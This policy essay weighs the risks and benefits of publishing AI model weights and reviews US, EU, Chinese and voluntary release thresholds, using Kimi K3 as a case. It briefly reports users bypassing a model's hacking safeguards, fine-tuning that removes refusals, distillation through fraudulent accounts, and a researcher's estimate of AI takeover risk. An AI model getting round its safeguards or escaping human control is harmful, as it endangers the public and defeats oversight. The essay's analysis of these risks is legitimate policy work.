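**Software flaws.** When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, an attacker can exploit it and the maker can repair it for everyone. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This work helps defenders, but a developer could provide many of the same benefits before publishing the weights by giving the model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

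Wide access helps the defenders whom such a programme leaves out, but it also helps attackers in ways that a count of repaired flaws doesn't measure. After a break-in at Hugging Face, the company wrote in a passage quoted by Latent Space (2026) that AI agents let an attacker test more routes into a network and replace failed ones faster, while defenders have more evidence to interpret. An old password left on a forgotten server therefore becomes more dangerous, even if nobody discovers a new flaw.

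A short period of restricted access is a compromise, but how long it can last depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *Moonshot's Red Queen* considers two months reasonable when open models are at least six months behind. It suggests the gap may now be about five months, counted from the end of a new model's main training. Two months of restricted access would then leave other defenders at most three months with the closed model before an open one caught up, and less once further training and testing are included. The essay concludes that withholding a model from defenders may now be the larger risk. This is a good argument against long restrictions, though a company that maintains essential software may still gain a lot from two months.

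In old infrastructure, attackers probably gain more from a better model than defenders do, because operators often know about weaknesses that they can't repair. Suppose a water company can install 20 fixes a month and a model finds 100 flaws in its systems. A better model that finds 200 doesn't help the company install more fixes, but it gives an attacker twice as many flaws to choose from. Patches can even increase the risk for operators who are slow to install them, since attackers study a patch to learn what it repairs.

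Operators can defend old equipment without patching it. They can disconnect it from the internet, watch for intruders, and use a model to analyse their logs, as Hugging Face did. A large electricity company could do this itself with an open-weight model. A small water company with no security staff would probably need a contractor, who could use a closed model with trusted access.

**Public information.** The persuasion experiments suggested that open weights give a propagandist little advantage in a single conversation. Fact-checkers don't gain much either, because they can use closed models and rarely need to submit material that filters would block. Open weights are more useful for running fake accounts, but platforms can remove those accounts whichever model wrote the posts.

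The balance between protection and harm is much worse for sexual deepfakes. Access to the generator that produced the images does not protect a victim, and proving that a picture is fake does not undo the humiliation. A government could therefore reasonably treat an image generator more strictly than a language model that finds software flaws.

### Accepting one risk to reduce another

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected that publishing the weights of models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. He still thought that publishing them would probably do more good than harm.

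He based his estimate of deaths on Covid-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and 100,000 would require about 0.33 points, or some chance of a deadlier pandemic. He valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that ordinary economic benefits could match it. The savings that Nagle and Yue measured are below that range.

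The benefit he had in mind was a lower risk that AI systems escape human control and seize power. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30 percent. Open weights might make one less likely because they let researchers outside AI companies study and retrain capable models, and help the public understand what AI can do.

A rough calculation shows why this could outweigh so many deaths. Greenblatt suggested that takeover and other dangers might kill 20 percent of humanity in expectation, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open releases would save 100,000 lives if it reduced that toll by just one part in 16,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and an equally small increase would cause 100,000 more deaths instead. Greenblatt also notes that open weights may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful.

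Researchers also may not need the largest models. One critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek R1 and mostly worked with much smaller open models. If so, withholding only the most capable models would preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the research benefit of open weights would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

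He did not campaign for such releases, because the deaths would be fairly predictable and the benefit uncertain. He also wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data and DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. He expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could greatly speed up AI research, or could spread and sustain themselves without human help. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* likewise values open models for research but warns that attackers may gain the advantage in the long run. Even if people protect their infrastructure, it says, "human bodies are a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface".

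### How much harm a restriction would prevent

A restriction prevents harm only if it stops criminals or leaves them with worse tools. Suppose that 100 criminals would misuse a new American model, and the government blocks its release. Sixty use a Chinese open-weight model instead, 20 use an older model they have already downloaded, and 10 get around the safeguards on a closed model. The restriction stops the other 10. If the substitutes are just as good, the restriction prevents 10 percent of the harm. If each substitute lets a criminal do only 80 percent as much damage, it prevents another 18 percent, for a total of 28 percent.

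These numbers are invented, but they show what a government would need to find out. The answer also depends on the kind of restriction.

| Restriction | Whom it affects | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | Companies that obey the law | Criminals |
| Removal from hosting sites | Casual users | People who have copies or know where to find them |
| Ban on one country's developers publishing weights | Everyone who wanted those models | Anyone content with a foreign model |
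| Delay before publication | Everyone, for a time | Anyone able to wait or use another model |
| Limits on distillation | Developers who copy closed models | Developers who hide their identity or train independently |

A ban on lawful business use has the worst balance of drawbacks to benefits, for the reason Amodei gave, and it would take a tool away from companies like Hugging Face. Other dangers may still justify it, such as a hidden flaw in a model that runs inside a power company. But that danger depends on where the model comes from, and a closed foreign model could have the same flaw.

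When one country restricts its developers, developers elsewhere can fill the gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to an article in Lawfare. Training takes far longer than a day, so both alternatives must already have been in development when the restriction was imposed.

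The quality of those alternatives is disputed. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at a fifth of the cost, whereas CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On CAISI's figures, restricting the best American models would have denied users about half a year of progress. If China adopts the controls it is considering, a restriction elsewhere would prevent more harm.

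Distillation is another way around a restriction. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

Taboga gives a reason to think that copied answers have limits. A model trained to imitate another learns what to do in situations that the original reached, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a small, independent chance ε of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in a task of T steps is:

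**Chance of an error = 1 − (1 − ε)^T**

If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 percent in a ten-step task and 63 percent in a hundred-step task. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, should therefore work better for answering questions than for carrying out a long attack. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro later completed long attacks on simulated networks, so either Moonshot overcame this problem with its own training or distillation was not the main source of the model's ability.

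A government worried about distillation could act against it directly. Truth on the Market points out that the conduct the US government objected to involved fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not the publication of weights. Penalties for fraud would not affect honest developers of open models, but such penalties are hard to enforce against companies in China.

### What American law allows

Export controls are the fastest legal tool the American government has used against AI models. The Commerce Department can require a single company to obtain a licence by sending it a letter, without first making a public rule. It restricted Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 this way in June 2026, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Fable was evidently back in service by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to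 use it.

Lawfare called this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. The government acted on a weakness in the safeguards, without waiting for demonstrated harm. The letter did not apply to GLM-5.2, although that model refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's test.

The legal basis for the letter is uncertain. Under American rules, giving technology or source code to a foreign person can count as an export even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether a hosted model gives its users technology or source code. The government could argue that it does, because a user can distil the model from its answers. But under the rules, potential access alone is not a release, and they exclude object code, the form of a program that machines run and people can't easily read. Weights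 arguably resemble object code more than source code.

Export controls fit open weights even less well. They generally exclude software and information already published. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule restricted the weights of some advanced closed models but not open-weight ones, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Export controls also govern what leaves the United States, so they cannot directly stop an American from downloading Kimi K3. For that, the government would need sanctions or import rules. According to another article in Just Security, controls on open models will probably be porous, and how each model is released should depend on its risks.

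The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, could also limit a ban on publishing weights. Such a ban would be a prior restraint, which stops a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program he had written. He sued, and a district court held that its source code was speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, as an article in Lawfare recounts. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case. The district court relied partly on the fact that people can read source code, but nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading a file of 2.8 trillion model weights.

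Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably does not, though they describe limits on open release as a prior restraint. A writer in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech". If that is right, a restriction would have to pass the strictest constitutional test, under which the government must show a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary.

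Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the constitutional question open but still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and justify any ban in court, and the court had to rule promptly. A two-month delay for testing could be designed to meet these conditions much more easily than an indefinite ban.

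The government's reason for a restriction would also matter. Blocking a release because the model can break into hospital networks targets what the model does, regardless of the opinions it expresses, while blocking one because the model writes persuasive political falsehoods targets the content of speech. American law is therefore a greater obstacle to restrictions meant to protect public information than to those meant to protect infrastructure.

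## Thresholds and release rules now proposed or in force

A threshold is a measured value that triggers a duty or restriction once it is reached. A government that sets one announces in advance what evidence it will act on, so developers can find out before training a model which rules will apply. Governments and companies have set or proposed several thresholds for AI models. Most trigger paperwork or testing, and none would clearly have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

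### Five things a rule can measure

| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive models, before anyone can download them | Small but dangerous models, and gains from better methods | Distil a stronger model |
| Model size | Very large models | Small models that match older large ones | Publish a version just under the limit |
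| Tested capability | A specific dangerous ability in a model of any size | Abilities nobody tested | Repeat the test and report the best result |
| Position relative to the frontier | Releases that offer something new | Dangers that all leading models share | Wait for a rival to release first |
| Observed harm | Dangers that the tests missed | Misuse that nobody traced | Avoid looking for misuse |

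**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start, so a government can learn of a powerful model months before its release. A common approximation is:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text**

Many large models, including Kimi K3, use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them per token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25, although K2 was among the largest open-weight models at the time.

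Better methods also weaken a compute threshold over time. Moonshot raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent with K3, according to *China Focus* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. At 3.5 times the earlier efficiency, about 2.9 × 10^25 operations would achieve what used to take 10^26. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, has a similar effect because the developer's total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

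**Model size** is even easier to check, since anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but it is a worse guide to ability. *Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older and much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of tests. Only the 70B model was big enough to meet the US government's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which required tens of billions of parameters.

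Size thresholds also miss sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery, the harms with the clearest link to open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that people make them with generators far below that size. The Stable Diffusion 3 models, for example, had between 800 million and 8 billion parameters. Some tools for designing biological molecules are smaller still.

**Tested capability** is closest to what a government wants to know, but a cut-off turns a noisy measurement into a yes or a no. Suppose a rule flags any model that completes a simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts. The rule would flag a model with a true success rate of 20 percent about a third of the time, and would miss one with a rate of 40 percent about one time in six. If the developer could take the test three times and submit only the lowest score, the chance of missing the second model would rise to 42 percent.

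More attempts make both errors rarer. With 40 attempts and a cut-off of 12 successes, testers would flag the weaker model about 9 percent of the time and miss the stronger one about 7 percent of the time. Attempts on the British ranges have often cost less than $100 each, so testers can afford to run 40. They would still have to test an altered version of the model, for the reasons OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed.

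**Position relative to the frontier** means how a model compares with the most capable ones already available. This test focuses attention on releases that might add something new, but its baseline moves, so a model can pass because other models have become more dangerous.

Using **observed harm** as the trigger for restrictions requires no forecast, but it is the slowest trigger for open weights, and it rewards developers who don't investigate how people use their models.

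These measures work better in combination. A government could use compute to decide which large models need testing, test results to decide what happens to them, and reports of harm to correct the tests. It would need a separate rule for small image generators, which the compute measure would never select.

### America's plan to monitor and then act

NTIA considered three approaches to open weights in 2024: restricting them, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and leaving them alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring because it judged the evidence on marginal risk too weak to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future.

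NTIA also argued that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to gather, because researchers learn from open models. This argument is only partly convincing, because the agency treated the abilities of closed models as a good early sign of what open ones would later do, and a government can study those abilities without anyone publishing weights. But it can learn much less from closed models about how outsiders alter a model or what benefits they get from it.

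The plan had three steps:

1. Collect evidence about the risks and benefits of open models, and about how far they trail closed ones.
2. Evaluate that evidence against thresholds set for each risk.
3. Act when a threshold is crossed and the marginal risk substantially outweighs the benefit.

For each risk, officials would choose early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. In an invented example, the indicator for attacks on hospitals might be how often the best closed model takes over a simulated hospital network with active defenders, and the threshold might be half of all attempts. If the closed model crossed that threshold, officials would take it as a sign that an open model with the same ability was probably coming.

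NTIA called the time before that open model arrives the "policymaking runway", which is another name for the capability lag. AISI estimates that this lag is four to seven months for hacking. Few governments can design a new rule that quickly, so officials would have to prepare the response before the closed model crossed the threshold.

NTIA listed responses other than restricting weights, including better filters for fraudulent email, limits on the reach of disinformation campaigns and controls on dangerous physical materials. A government could also take stricter measures, such as allowing only hosted access to a model or making platforms remove its weights. The agency thought these restrictions should require significant evidence of risk.

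Only part of the plan survives. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report. The government's AI Safety Institute, which the agency had expected to test leading models, later became CAISI. CAISI now carries out some of the first two steps by measuring how far open models trail closed ones.

The third step is largely missing. The administration's August 2026 testing framework does not restrict open models after release, so a bad result from CAISI has no fixed consequence. When officials considered measures against Chinese models in July 2026, they were reacting to the launch of one impressive model without an agreed threshold to apply, which the 2024 plan was meant to prevent.

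### Europe's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

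Under the Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A model loses this exemption once it counts as posing systemic risk. The developer then has to evaluate it, test it against simulated attackers, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last duty makes little sense once the weights are public. A developer can also lose the exemption by using a restrictive licence, such as one that allows only research or bars companies with many users. Kimi K2's licence, which requires the largest products to display the model's name, would be a borderline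 case.

Crossing the threshold does not stop a release. The Act relies on the developer to find the risks and reduce them, although companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a published model also becomes responsible for it, as its "provider", if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training compute. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold would usually miss someone who removes the safeguards and republishes the weights. It would apply to a company that extensively retrains a model for legitimate customers.

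### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November.

According to 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by an account linked to the state broadcaster, the draft has three numerical tests for large models: more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability ranked in the global top ten. Meeting one of them is apparently enough, since *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from 财新网 (Caixin), reports simply that the draft restricts models above 2 trillion parameters.

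The top-ten test is the least stable of the three. American companies sell several versions of each model, so a few new releases could push a Chinese model out of the top ten without making it any less dangerous. The result would also depend on who does the ranking.

Other triggers do not depend on size. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core data, and restrict those trained on "important" data. It would also restrict AI agents above a certain performance level, and ban the export of agents built mainly for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure or defence.

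Publishing weights appears to count as an export, but a licence would be easy to get. In answers reported by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the ministry listed open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences, which are approved more or less on filing. The controls don't cover technology that is already public. A company could also let foreigners use a restricted model through an interface, an app or a website without a licence.

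A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, and the ministry would scrutinise this more closely than the publication of weights. If the aim were only to prevent misuse, publication should get the closer scrutiny, because anybody can download published weights, whereas the customer is one known company. The draft makes more sense as a way to control who acquires valuable technology while keeping the influence that Chinese developers gain from open models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise describes the draft as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital to national security and its competition with Washington.

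The ministry also cites misuse among its reasons. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, because attackers could use it against critical infrastructure. It would restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Automatic licences can help only with restricted technology, since companies cannot get a licence to export banned technology. If officials decided that the ban covered a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, they could block the release of its weights. This part of the draft is the most relevant to misuse, and its effect depends on how officials classify a model that can both repair and attack software.

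Under an interim rule that took effect with the notice, companies must register before exporting any technology on the list, and state the recipient, country and purpose. The rule applies until the ministries adopt the final list. These requirements suit a sale to one customer much better than the release of a file that anyone may download. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to 华尔街见闻. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

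The ministries expect to revise the thresholds. They plan to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This approach is sensible for protecting a commercial lead but less suitable for preventing misuse, because an older model can still be used to break into an outdated hospital network.

### Release in tiers

Rules can also sort releases into several tiers instead of simply allowing or forbidding them. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI helped to write, has three zones:

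| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, then watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or gives access to approved users while it evaluates the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a fixed "red line" | Suspends or postpones the release |

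If people discover only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework relies on hosting sites, defenders and other companies to limit the damage.

The developer chooses a zone by weighing together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an expert could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot monitor the open model's use and more people can alter it. For example, a company might restrict a closed model once it completes a simulated attack in half its attempts, but restrict an open one once it succeeds in a fifth.

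That principle is sound, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for it. Developers make one overall judgement instead of testing each factor separately, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. The fourth factor is especially difficult because a country with well-protected hospitals could withstand a release that would overwhelm another country, yet developers publish weights to the whole world at once. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared countries, and few capable models would be green by that standard.

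A release that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets simpler checks.

Moonshot's rule is also relative. The company aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it should not release a model that is better at hacking than every existing model, open or closed. This does constrain releases, and it ensures that some defenders could already be using a stronger model when Moonshot's becomes available.

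The weakness of Moonshot's rule is that the frontier includes abilities the public cannot use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest British range only with its safeguards against hacking switched off. An open model slightly below that level would comply with the rule and could still be the most useful hacking tool ever available to ordinary criminals. The rule also lets Moonshot match a closed model the day after its release, which would leave defenders no time to prepare. It would protect them better if it required a minimum gap, such as six months, between a closed model reaching a dangerous ability and Moonshot publishing weights with the same ability.

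### Kimi K3 under each rule

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it above China's size limit. Xinhua reported that it ranked third in overall intelligence in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A rough estimate of its training compute is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and well below 10^26. This estimate assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens and that K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as K2 did, about 3.2 percent, or 90 billion parameters.

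California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires their developers to publish safety information before release, but does not give the state a general power to block a release.

| Rule | Result for Kimi K3 | Evidence that decides it | Does it measure harm to public information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's plan (2024) | Allowed and monitored, unless it crossed a threshold | Early indicators for each risk | Possible, but no threshold set |
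| US testing framework (August 2026) | Allowed | None, once the weights are public | No |
| EU AI Act | Tested, but not blocked | Compute, probably above 10^25 | Not in the trigger, though the Code requires a study of manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed, probably outside the law | Compute, probably below 10^26 | No |
| China's draft | Allowed because it is already public; a similar new model would need to register | Size and global rank | Not in the three numerical tests |
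| Framework by Tse and colleagues | Probably delayed for more tests and a staged release | Hacking tests, including on altered versions | Yes, a red line for large-scale persuasion |
| Moonshot's own rule | Allowed | Hacking ability below that of the best closed models | No |
| Waiting for demonstrated harm | Allowed | No harm could have occurred before release | Only after the damage |

It is a judgement that the framework by Tse and colleagues would have delayed K3's release, since K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. But K3 had once taken over a whole simulated network, and the British and American institutes had not tested a version retrained for hacking, a kind of worst-case test that is necessary under the framework. The institutes reported before Moonshot published the weights, but no rule made the release depend on their findings.

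Allowing K3's release was defensible on the evidence available in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case. It is much better at hacking than K3, but as a further-trained version of K3 it presumably has the same number of parameters, so a size threshold would treat the two models the same way. Of the rules in the table, only those based on tested ability could lead to different decisions, and Moonshot's rule would allow both models because OpenAI's best models were stronger.

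### The missing measure of information harm

Few of these rules include a measure of harm to public information. NTIA recommended research into how AI affects the information people receive and how they behave as a result, but set no threshold for these effects. European companies that sign the Code must examine harmful manipulation only if their model counts as posing systemic risk, which usually depends on compute. The framework by Tse and colleagues has a red line for persuasion but is voluntary.

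A government could easily write a persuasion threshold, such as a rule restricting any open model that changes opinions more than professional canvassers do, but making it useful would be hard. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop appears to have passed that threshold already with help from a scoring model, though the comparison is between different experiments. The rule would therefore flag nearly every new release while doing little to reduce the risk.

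A threshold based on reach, such as the number of people a covert campaign contacts through fake accounts, would be closer to the actual harm. But reach depends on the campaign and the platform, and nobody can measure it before a model's release. So a developer could not use this threshold to decide whether to publish the weights, though a platform could use it to decide when to remove a network of accounts.
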